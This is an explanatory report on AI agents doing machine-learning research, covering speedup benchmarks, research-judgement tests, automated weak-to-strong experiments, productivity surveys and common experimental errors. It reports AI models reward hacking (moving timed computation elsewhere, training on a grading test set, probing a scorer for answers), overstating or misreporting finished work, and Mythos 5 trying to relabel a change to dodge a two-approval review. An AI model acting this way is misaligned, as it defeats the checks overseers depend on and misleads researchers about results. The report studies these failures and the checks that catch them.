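Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives the scores in between. It also covers a similar test on a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a processor.

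| Who did the task | Training code, average speedup | Kernel, best speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | About 3× | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 252× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34× | 190× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.9× | 399× |
| Skilled person (Anthropic's estimates) | 4× in 4–8 hours | 4× in 1 hour, 200× in 8 hours, 300× in 40 hours |

These multiples are a poor measure of skill because they don't rise in proportion to effort. On the kernel, a person needs seven more hours to go from 4× to 200×, but another 32 to go from 200× to 300×. So a model that reaches 52× on the training code isn't thirteen times as good as a person who reaches 4×. The multiples also depend on the harness, and Opus 4.6 reached 427× on the kernel with an experimental harness, more than Mythos Preview reached with the standard one.

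Anthropic checked the scores even when the goal was fixed. In the training test, Mythos Preview found a way to cheat by moving the calculation into a function outside the timed part of the program, so that the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded the runs that its checks had flagged, and people reviewed the highest-scoring runs.

The speed test starts from code with plenty of room for improvement. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, starts from code that is much harder to improve. People had been improving it for nearly two years when METR (2026) set agents to work on a March 2026 version that trained the model in about 86 seconds.

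METR studied how much an agent could achieve before a person became better value. From interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It then did six agent runs to estimate each one's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would have achieved as much as the agent. After METR had spent more than $10,000, its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of only about 1.2%.

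The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but METR found no gains when it retested their final code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, though METR thinks only about 70% of the best models' changes would meet the contest maintainer's standards.

In METR's apple-picking analogy for optimisation, an agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement will do well until those run out, then stall however much anyone spends on it. This would explain why agents greatly improve Anthropic's starting code but make only modest gains on code that people have already optimised. However, METR's harness was probably inefficient, and the experiment measured agents working alone. A person using an agent to test her own ideas might do better than either would alone.

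Researchers also act on choices like these in real work. When the upgrade described earlier began crashing training jobs at Anthropic, Claude chose which settings to test on the cluster. Claude could reproduce the crash and confirm that the fix stopped it, so the engineer didn't have to take the diagnosis on trust. Giving Claude access to the cluster during a live incident required more trust, because a bad change could have stopped other jobs too.

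In April 2026, Anthropic shipped over 800 fixes by Claude that made one class of errors in its API (the interface other programs use to access its models) a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Nobody can have read the fixes as carefully as a person who spent four years writing them, so Anthropic probably relied on the falling error count for much of the checking.

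### The next step in an investigation

Someone investigating a problem, such as why a model did badly on a benchmark, has to keep deciding what to look at next and may not learn for hours whether a decision was good. Anthropic tested Claude on decisions like this, using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems.

In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher sent the work off course before it got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work from before that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the researcher's or the model's next step was better. Across 129 such moments, the judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos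 Preview in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

In the data experiment, a detour might begin when the model trained on papers scores surprisingly badly. The researcher spends an afternoon cleaning the papers again, then discovers that the two runs used different batch sizes. Anthropic's test would show another model everything up to the start of that afternoon. If that model suggested comparing the configuration files first, its suggestion would probably beat the researcher's choice.

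The 64% doesn't show that Claude now has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because of how the moments were chosen. If a researcher and a model have equal judgement, each might independently make a good choice 80% of the time. At the moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will still have chosen well about 80% of the time. A comparison limited to those moments will therefore strongly favour the model, even though its judgement is no better.

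Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The two results allow a rough estimate of how a model would do overall. If researchers choose badly at a share *q* of moments, the model has the better suggestion at a share of about

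0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

This is more than half only if *q* is above 0.68, so researchers would have to go wrong in over two thirds of their decisions. If they went wrong in one in five, the model would do better about 29% of the time. The calculation is crude, because the 20% covers several models and neither set of moments is a random sample, but it suggests that researchers were still ahead.

The judge is another weakness. It had information about where the researcher's step had led, but nobody had carried out the model's suggestion, so any problems with it never came to light. The test on strong moments shows that the judge doesn't simply prefer Claude, but an untried plan still has an advantage over a step known to have been a detour.

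The comparison between models is fairer because the same kind of judge scored them on the same kind of moments. With 129 moments, each score has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a rise of 13 points is probably a real improvement, though its size is uncertain.

Researchers did not have to follow any of these suggestions. The results would justify asking Claude for a second opinion when an investigation seems stuck. Letting it choose every step is riskier, because it would also overrule researchers when they were right, and they can't tell at the time whether they or Claude are right.

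### Designing experiments within a given problem

In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents went further and designed every experiment themselves. The research problem was how people could supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers can study a version of this today by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The student learns from the teacher's answers, many of which are wrong, and the aim is for it to outperform the teacher.

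Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *c* is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers, and *s* is the student's accuracy with the method under test. If *w* is 60% and *c* is 80%, a method with an *s* of 70% has recovered half the gap between *w* and *c*.

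Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best one recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code. They recovered 97% of the gap in a combined 800 hours, and their compute and model use cost about $18,000.

This result is striking, but the researchers and the agents had different jobs. The researchers tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. The agents also had far more time. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. At the $150 an hour that METR used for NanoGPT contributors, the researchers' labour alone would cost nearly $17,000, which is similar to the total cost of the agents' work, but the agents could try many more things for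 that money.

People chose the problem, the data and the scoring rule, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. To test how much these directions mattered, Wen and colleagues ran another nine agents without them. That team improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Its agents soon settled on the same few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

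More detailed guidance didn't help either. In smaller development runs, agents did worse with a fixed workflow than with none, because it made them run full experiments before they had tested an idea on a small scale. They also did much worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance. After setting the problem, people helped most by starting the agents in different directions and then letting them work without further guidance.

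The project also gives some reason to doubt researchers' own taste. Agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One of these methods, which they considered "alien", recovered 75% of the gap by picking training examples according to how well the teacher's answers matched patterns inside the student. Wen and colleagues suggest that research may need varied attempts more than taste, at least if one judges taste only by results.

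That argument is strongest when each attempt takes little compute, as in the project, where each training run took less than two hours. A single run in the data experiment takes a day and a half on eight processors, so a group can't try everything. Someone has to guess which few experiments are worth running, and the project doesn't show whether agents can do this well.

Wen and colleagues didn't trust the agents' scores without further tests. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. None of the researchers had foreseen the agents' tricks, and after the researchers patched the old ones, new ones appeared.

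The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding problems. The best one worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried a method that had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, this time on Claude Sonnet 4.0 in Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

This was a single attempt, using a different method from the one that scored 97%. Wen and colleagues suspect that their technique for getting the larger model's own assessment of each response was too simple. Still, researchers spent real resources on an agent's idea that didn't work. The method's high score on small models justified trying it, but was weak evidence that it would work on the larger one.

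Anthropic continued in this direction in August 2026 with *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. The researchers gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed the training methods and data, and the best methods significantly reduced the targeted behaviour. People had again picked problems that public benchmarks could already measure.

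*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, compared how well different models make such choices. The company ran 153 attempts with 18 models on another version of the NanoGPT speedrun, where the aim is to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, and GPT-5.5 only 8.1%.

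Prime Intellect found that the models mostly proposed the same ideas but differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and what they concluded. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single bad run, or concluded from a crash in their own code that the idea didn't work. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results using three random seeds, and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed.

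The instructions also gave a slightly high estimate of the noise between runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on this estimate, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. Deciding which results to believe is one of the skills researchers are supposed to keep, so this is some evidence that the best models are acquiring it.

The exact ranking is less reliable because Prime Intellect started most models at least three times and continued only the most promising attempt. Fable 5's best run also lasted 8.7 days, longer than any other model's. That run had closed about 41% of the gap after 24 hours. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, or about 8% of the gap.

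### New ideas and the choice of problem

None of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The history of the speedrun is another place to look for original ideas, because it shows what people and agents have each contributed to the same program. In April 2026, METR (2026) used Claude Code to help classify all 77 records set since May 2024 by how original each idea was and where it came from. Those records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

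Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. In each case the agent was a specialised research system, not a general coding agent such as Claude Code. METR rated the ideas behind these records as shallow or moderate, and all four used or adapted existing techniques. By contrast, people had contributed breakthroughs such as the Muon optimiser, which other companies later used to train much larger models.

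Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Only about a third of the records since January 2025 were inventions, so about one in five random samples of four would include none. METR found that the agents' records looked much like recent human ones.

"Shallow" changes also matter more than the word suggests. Shallow and moderate ideas together account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold total speedup. One person got a 30% speedup mainly by switching to a newly released library. An agent called Station found that the compiled program was ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

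It's unclear how much credit the agents deserve, because METR doesn't know how closely people directed them, how many attempts failed or how much compute they used. The contest also requires little trust in anyone's taste, since researchers can measure whether a change makes training faster.

An outside group tested Mythos Preview's ideas more directly, on a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution. According to the model's system card, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The group estimated from a simpler version of the task that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, build and test those four. But the model judged the quality of its ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The group thought it missed the fifth insight because of these weaknesses and a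 lack of time.

If a model can generate good ideas but can't pick them out, a person still has to choose. In May 2026, one Anthropic employee described the division of labour similarly: "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them".

People can also give an agent too much credit. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company followed up, every contribution was real but smaller than claimed or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic looked only into claims of success, so it wouldn't have noticed contributions people had underrated.

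No one seems to have published a test of whether an agent can choose a good research problem. Such a test would be hard to design because a problem's value may not become clear for years. The nearest evidence is how much people delegate to agents. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, people still made about 70% of the planning decisions, though most of these were smaller than choosing a problem for a research team to work on for a year.

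### Could a model replace an entry-level researcher?

Anthropic has asked its staff more broadly whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. It surveyed 16 people on how likely it was that Claude Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met this standard. The company relied heavily on the survey in its February 2026 risk report because most of its automated tests had become too easy for its models.

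In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the survey in detail. The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Respondents who saw almost no chance and those who put it at 45% would both have chosen this answer, so even a unanimous "unlikely" would be compatible with a substantial probability.

The result was not unanimous at first, as five of the 16 gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, and said they had either been thinking of a different standard or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but noted that employees may feel some pressure to lower their answers when their employer asks about them. METR also found that one of the five never answered the question directly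 and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

The form may also have nudged people towards low answers. Respondents first read that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a risk threshold. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for chances below 1%.

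METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

Anthropic repeated the survey with 18 people for Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Staff said the model's weaknesses included taste, checking its own work, understanding the organisation's priorities and managing a vague task for a week. Anthropic didn't discuss the answers with respondents this time, but suspected that the numbers would fall if it did.

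Before any follow-up, five of 16 people rated Opus 4.6 above "unlikely", and at most five of 18 gave Mythos Preview even odds or better. Mythos Preview is clearly stronger on Anthropic's other tests, so either the company's staff had become harder to impress or, more likely, these surveys are too small and the question too ambiguous to detect progress.

Anthropic concluded that the results were consistent with Mythos Preview not being a drop-in replacement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company should have asked whether the results ruled out its being one, and that they didn't. His criticism is fair, because the views of eighteen people who disagree can't rule out much.

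Anthropic relied less on the survey than on its experience of using Mythos Preview every day and looking for work it could take over. From this, the company judged that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. This experience is better evidence of trust than a survey because it reflects what happened when people tried to rely on the model, but it is hard for outsiders to assess. One Anthropic official made the judgement after talking to employees and observing their work, and the company was less confident in it than in its judgement of any earlier model.

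Anthropic still rated a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, well below its human researchers and engineers in the model's card. Outside reviewers are less sure how long such statements will remain reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

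METR had also argued in May that whether agents can replace researchers is not the decisive question. Research could still speed up enormously if agents did all of the coding, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction. Agents could do all of this without anyone trusting them to choose a problem.

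## What errors do agents make in experiments, and how are they caught?

If agents write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, the people who choose the direction need to be able to trust those results. This is harder in research than in ordinary software, because a faulty experiment usually still returns a plausible number. When an export button breaks, no file appears and somebody complains, but a training run with the wrong batch size still produces a model and a score. The model might score 41% on a science benchmark when it should have scored 43%, and 41% wouldn't look wrong because nobody knew the correct score beforehand.

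*Why Coding Agents Fail at ML (and How to Fix It)* (2026), a data scientist's abstract for a EuroPython conference poster, draws a similar distinction between software and machine learning. Success in software is often local and binary. In machine learning, correct code is only a prerequisite, and success depends on how models behave across repeated experiments, which can't be measured until training and evaluation have finished.

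The best-documented errors are described in Anthropic's system cards, so most of the cases below involve Claude. Anthropic picked these cases to illustrate its models' weaknesses, and many come from engineering work. They show which kinds of error occur, but not how often each one spoils an experiment.

### Silent bugs and unfair comparisons

A silent bug lets a program finish normally with a wrong result. Anthropic found one in its own speed test for training code. Training time depends on the computer's central processor, and the test ran on virtual machines whose processor types varied, so a model's score depended partly on which type it got. The bug affected every run until June 2026, when Anthropic repeated the test on a single type of processor, with about 30 attempts per model.

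| Model | Published speedup | Speedup in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0× | 4.0× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1× | 30.8× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8× | 50.7× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4× | 60.8× |

(Anthropic's list of published scores doesn't quite match its earlier system card, which gave 34× for Opus 4.6 and 51.9× for Mythos Preview.)

Opus 4.7 scored only 16% better than Opus 4.6 in the published results but 65% better in the rerun, so differences in hardware had probably hidden most of the improvement. The rerun still showed rapid progress overall. The case shows that a bug can go unnoticed for a long time in a test that a frontier lab relied on for about a year, but it isn't evidence that agents cause such bugs, because Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty setup.

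A comparison can also be unfair without any bug, usually because the new method was tuned carefully and the old one was neglected. In the Berlin group's optimiser project, the reference code had left a standard technique out of the older optimiser, so anyone who saw only the total improvement would have given the new idea too much credit. In the data experiment, an agent might adjust the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's weights) until the mixture with papers trains well, but leave the ordinary mixture on its default setting. Checking each run separately would not reveal the problem.

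### Leaked answers and shortcuts

If test questions get into the training data, the score partly measures memory. This often happens by accident. In the data experiment, for example, some of the research papers might quote questions from the science benchmark. Anthropic found a more blatant case in one of its automated tests, where Mythos Preview had to build a model that forecasts a series of numbers. Mythos Preview located the test set used for grading and trained its forecasting model on it.

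Anthropic saw this in the same set of tests in which a model moved a calculation outside the timed part of a program, and it had not seen either behavior in these tests before. Researchers call such behavior reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A more capable model can find more of these shortcuts, so a test that was safe with last year's agents may no longer be safe.

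An agent can also follow every rule and still measure the wrong thing. In a June evaluation, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and found that it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Automatic checks are unlikely to catch this error because there is no agreed measure to check against.

Models also seem to be improving fastest where success is easy to measure. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, METR reports impressive results on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, but below-expert performance on an open-ended research task and a test of conceptual reasoning. When METR (2026) evaluated the next model, Mythos 5.2, it again found a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks.

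### Luck that looks like progress

After Mythos Preview finished speeding up a program for a user, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly by rerunning identical code. The program typically took about 7.58 microseconds, and when one run took 7.473, the model recorded it as "NEW BEST". According to Anthropic, that is about two standard deviations below the typical time. If the timings follow a bell curve, three or four out of 160 identical runs should be at least that fast by chance. The model recorded the misleading number even though its own notes included the correct explanation, "lucky measurement".

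A lucky score can also end up in a report without anyone deliberately looking for one. Suppose an agent tests 20 changes to a training recipe, one at a time, and none has any effect. Random starting states and data order make each measured score vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The team knows the original recipe's score precisely because it has measured it many times. The agent reports the variant with the highest measured score.

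Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that one useless variant appears to gain less than *x* points. The chance that all 20 do is *F*(*x*)²⁰. This equals one half when *F*(*x*) is about 0.966, which happens at *x* = 0.91 on a bell curve with this spread. So half the time, the winner appears to gain more than 0.91 points. Its average apparent gain is slightly higher, at 1.87 standard deviations, or about 0.93 points.

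A single useless variant has only a 3% chance of appearing to gain 0.93 points or more, so a researcher who hears only about the best of 20 variants may find the result convincing. The apparent gain grows with the number of attempts, and the best of 100 useless variants would appear to gain about 1.25 points on average.

The team can catch the mistake by training the winning variant again with a new random seed. A useless variant has an expected gain of zero in the rerun, and its chance of showing another 0.93-point gain is back to 3%. One rerun may not settle the matter, because a useless variant still has an even chance of coming out slightly ahead. The average of four reruns is more reliable. Its standard deviation is 0.25 points, so a useless variant would show an average gain of more than half a point only about 2% of the time. The team should exclude the original score from this average,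 because the agent picked the variant based on that score.

Without a rerun, the error can also spoil later experiments. If the agent treats the lucky score as the one to beat, a later variant that really is half a point better than the original recipe would beat that score only about one time in five, so the agent would usually discard the first change that worked.

### Reports that claim more than the run shows

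Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version of Mythos 5 by its staff and counted 41 cases in which the model stated a guess as fact, 16 in which it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and 3 in which it invented key details. These are probably undercounts, because Claude did the search and was told to look for clear problems, and errors that the user has already pointed out are easier to spot than errors nobody noticed.

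While monitoring a new software release, Claude reported no errors, but it had searched for only one type of error while 77,000 of another type accumulated under different names. In another case, it described a rebuilt reporting workflow as "verified end-to-end" after running several checks but not the workflow itself, which failed as soon as the user tried it. Claude also wrote up a security problem from a test session in which nothing had happened.

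In one example from Mythos Preview, the model reported that a training run had finished, having processed 100% of its target tokens. The user doubted this, and when the model checked again, it found that it had mistaken the target token count for the number processed so far. The loss was also too high for a finished run. If the user had believed the report and run the benchmarks, they would have been testing a partly trained model, and the scores might not have looked unusual.

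Newer models still have this problem. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task, but it still often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and exaggerated how complete its work was. Anthropic also reported a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5, released a little earlier, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

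### Circling within one approach

An agent can waste time by choosing its experiments badly, even if each one is sound. In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this by comparing people and agents on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions and stores successive versions of people's public code. They reconstructed 4,465 human projects from 134 competitions. On seven of these competitions, they also ran two agent systems for up to 12 hours at a time: Codex, which keeps working on a single version of the code, and MLEvolve, which grows a tree of candidate solutions. This gave them 430 human and 207 agent histories to compare edit by edit.

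An edit counted as a pivot if it changed the underlying model, the data representation, the training objective or the validation method. People pivoted in 25% of their edits and Codex in 9%. Codex spent much of its time adjusting ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, and 78% of its ensemble edits only changed the weights of existing models. When people made this kind of reweighting edit, their next version was 5.8 percentage points less likely to improve, whereas adding or changing a model made improvement 6.4 points more likely. Neither kind of edit made a difference for Codex.

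MLEvolve pivoted in 58% of its edits, but the gains and losses that followed cancelled out, whereas people's pivots led to gains on average. So only Codex fits the description of an agent that keeps reworking one approach without making progress.

Codex and MLEvolve almost never went back to ideas they had dropped. The top human competitors returned to an earlier approach in 9% of the versions where this was possible, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they had gone back to. Codex returned once in all its runs, which Yan and colleagues attribute to chance, and MLEvolve never did. Codex recovered from bad scores more often than the top competitors, but it did so by tuning its current approach. Yan and colleagues think the agents mainly lack a searchable record of their own earlier work.

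Both systems also reran unchanged code to verify a result far less often than people did, even though this is the simplest protection against mistaking a lucky run for a real improvement. Rerunning helps only if the agent reports the typical result instead of the best one, as Mythos Preview's 160 reruns illustrate.

Yan and colleagues then gave Codex about a thousand tokens of planning advice based on what people did, and repeated it every 30 minutes. They banned endless small tweaks, asked for sound validation from the first version, and told the agent to check regularly whether it was stuck on one kind of task. Scores improved in five of the seven competitions and changed by no more than the noise in the other two. Repeating a prompt on the same schedule without the planning advice didn't help. But the agent took the bans too literally and completely stopped validating on a single held-out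 portion of the data, which the top human competitors still did in about a quarter of their versions.

These results may not apply to the agents that frontier labs use. Both systems ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, and in Prime Intellect's experiments the strongest models did repeat experiments with borderline results and retry rejected ideas. The people also had weeks to work, while the agents had 12 hours, and the study covered only the work that people made public. But strong models can search badly too. In the rerun of Anthropic's speed test, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 32.6×, well below its predecessor's 50.7×, because it typically stopped on its own after one round of follow-up improvements.

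### Checks and what they miss

Different checks catch different errors, and none catches all of them.

| Check | In the data experiment, it can catch | It can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written before the code | A batch size that differs between the two runs | Any problem nobody thought of |
| Fixed evaluation code | An agent dropping hard questions or changing the scoring | Leaked answers, or a flaw in the evaluation itself |
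| Repeated seeds | A two-point gain that was luck | An error that affects every run in the same way |
| A rerun from a clean state | A result that depends on a leftover file or an unrecorded edit | A bug in the saved code |
| A second model as reviewer | Suspicious code and claims that the logs don't support | Mistakes that both models make |
| A person reading code or raw outputs | A result that makes no sense to someone who knows the subject | Whatever they have no time to read |

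Writing the tests first stops an agent from shaping them around code that is already wrong. For the data experiment, a researcher could write a test that compares the two configuration files and fails if anything but the data differs. This would catch a halved batch size before the team used any GPU time. She could also run the benchmark on random guesses, which should score about 25% on questions with four possible answers. If they score 40%, the scoring code is broken.

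The poster describes a setup that takes some decisions away from the agent and has an ordinary program, not a language model, manage the search. The program allows only one kind of change per step and scores each version with the same fixed code. It gives each experiment its own clean copy of the project and its own log, and continues with a version only if there is statistical evidence that it is better. It also keeps a list of ideas already tried, because agents tend to lose track of them and propose them again in slightly different words. The Berlin group's written rules have similar aims, but an agent can ignore a written rule more easily than a program that controls what runs. The EuroPython abstract gives no results, so it is unclear how much this setup improves experiments.

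Fixed evaluation code would not have stopped Mythos Preview from training on the test set. Preventing that requires keeping the answers where the agent can't read them. Anthropic has people check the highest-scoring runs, which makes sense because luck, leaks and shortcuts all tend to raise a score. But these checks won't catch a bug that makes a good idea look bad. A team is much less likely to investigate a disappointing result than a surprisingly good one, and may drop the idea.

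Asking an agent to check its own work is a weaker safeguard. While Mythos Preview was writing a technical tutorial, the user asked it twice to check its facts and still found mistakes. The user then asked for a "triple-check", which turned up four more, including a reference to a function that didn't exist.

Asking the agent to run a test helps more. In another session, the same model first said that Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row, then said it doesn't, quoting outdated documentation from memory. The user asked it to try, and a single request showed that the API does accept them.

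A separate reviewer can catch some of what the first agent missed. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they enter the shared codebase. Anthropic's engineers had missed the bugs behind previous incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. In a retrospective test, the company found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs.

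This finding is about product code, and the figure for experiments could be quite different. The analysis covered only bugs that had caused incidents somebody noticed, and a bug in an experiment may never cause one. Many experiment scripts never enter the shared codebase, so a reviewer that reads changes before merging would not see them. A reviewer that reads only code also can't tell whether a two-point gain came from luck. Anthropic doesn't say how often the reviewer raises false alarms, and frequent ones could lead people to ignore it.

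Agents sometimes try to get around a review. An employee asked Mythos 5 to help merge a change that needed two approvals because an agent had written it. The model followed a note it had saved in its memory files and tried to relabel the change as the employee's work, so that it would need only one approval. Anthropic reports that a permission check blocked the attempt. Among the 886 everyday uses, the company counted nine cases in which Claude worked around a block instead of stopping.

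People caught most of the false reports described above, usually by running the program or asking a question when something seemed wrong. This requires someone who knows roughly what to expect and has time to check. Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Reading a small sample of raw outputs can be a better use of a reviewer's time than skimming all the code. In the data experiment, a researcher who reads 20 of the model's answers might notice that it is reciting a benchmark question word for word, which the average score would not reveal.

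## Do researchers with agents produce more research?

People who use agents report large gains. By 2026 they probably did get more done, but nobody seems to have published a controlled measurement of how much more research people produce with current agents. The evidence consists of surveys, two trials with software developers, a count of code and an outside assessment of one company. Even when an agent writes code in minutes, the researcher's overall gain can be modest, because explaining the task, checking the result and repairing it all take time.

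### What people at Anthropic report

In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, staff put their productivity gain at about 50% on average. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model.

A small survey of power users, done for an earlier model, gave a median of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a thread quoted by wunan, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong. The gap suggests that a few answers were very large.

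The models improved a lot between August and March, but the 1.5x and 4x figures are not directly comparable. The 2025 survey covered engineers and researchers in general, the 2026 poll covered research teams, and one figure is an average while the other is a median.

Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower than 4x. It suspects many respondents didn't think carefully about biases or what the question meant, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still considers the overall claim plausible.

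In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt objected that the 4x figure had no clear public meaning. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt calls the second meaning "serial labor acceleration". It is a much stronger claim than the first, because people with an agent do some work that they wouldn't bother to do without one.

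Greenblatt guessed about 1.55x by the stronger definition, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He had low confidence in this guess, but believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

### Speed and value

METR gives an example of how far the two meanings can drift apart. An academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a small website with an agent. By hand it would have taken 30 times as long. Nothing else that week goes any faster. Without AI, the same set of tasks would take

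0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks

So the academic can truthfully report working almost four times as fast. But without an agent, the academic would have spent the four hours on something else and not built the website. If the website is slightly more useful than that other work would have been, the value of the week's work has risen by a few percent.

For this reason, speed gains are usually larger than value gains. But value can sometimes increase more than speed, since an agent might let a researcher run one important experiment that they could not otherwise have run.

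Anthropic polled people about the kinds of projects they would have worked on even without AI, which should reduce the effect of new tasks they take on only because AI makes them easy. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about their current tasks instead, in which case the new tasks would still affect the results.

METR tried to separate the two quantities in its own survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026. It included 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 87 software engineers. One question was about speed, and the median answer was 3x. Three others were about value:

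- how many months last month's work, or work of equal value, would have taken without AI
- how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

The median answers to METR's questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR intended two of the questions to give matching answers, because someone who would have needed two months to do a month's work without AI would have produced half the value in one month. The answers didn't match, so part of the range comes from how the questions were worded.

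The sample may also be unrepresentative. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, its staff's networks and social media, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each. People who finish a long survey about AI at work may use it more than most, or have unusual views about it. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so having too many of them in the sample would raise the average.

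METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains of any group. They know about its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps, so they may have corrected for it, or overcorrected. They may also do different work from the other groups. METR leans weakly towards thinking their answers are more accurate.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see the work of two of them in public, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It thought agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work for only one of the seven, and suspected that even this person's gain was in speed or quantity.

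The median respondent put the value gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. Only the March 2025 figure can be roughly compared with a measurement.

### What the trials measured

METR's early-2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that both surveyed and timed the same people. Its 16 developers could use AI on a random selection of their tasks. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but those tasks took 19% longer.

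The slowdown is out of date, because the trial used models from the era of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the gap between belief and measurement still matters. In early 2025, the developers' estimate of their speed with AI was about 1.5 times the measured figure. If Anthropic's research staff overestimated by the same factor a year later, their 4x would really be a little under 3x. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor, though, since Anthropic's staff had far more practice with the tools.

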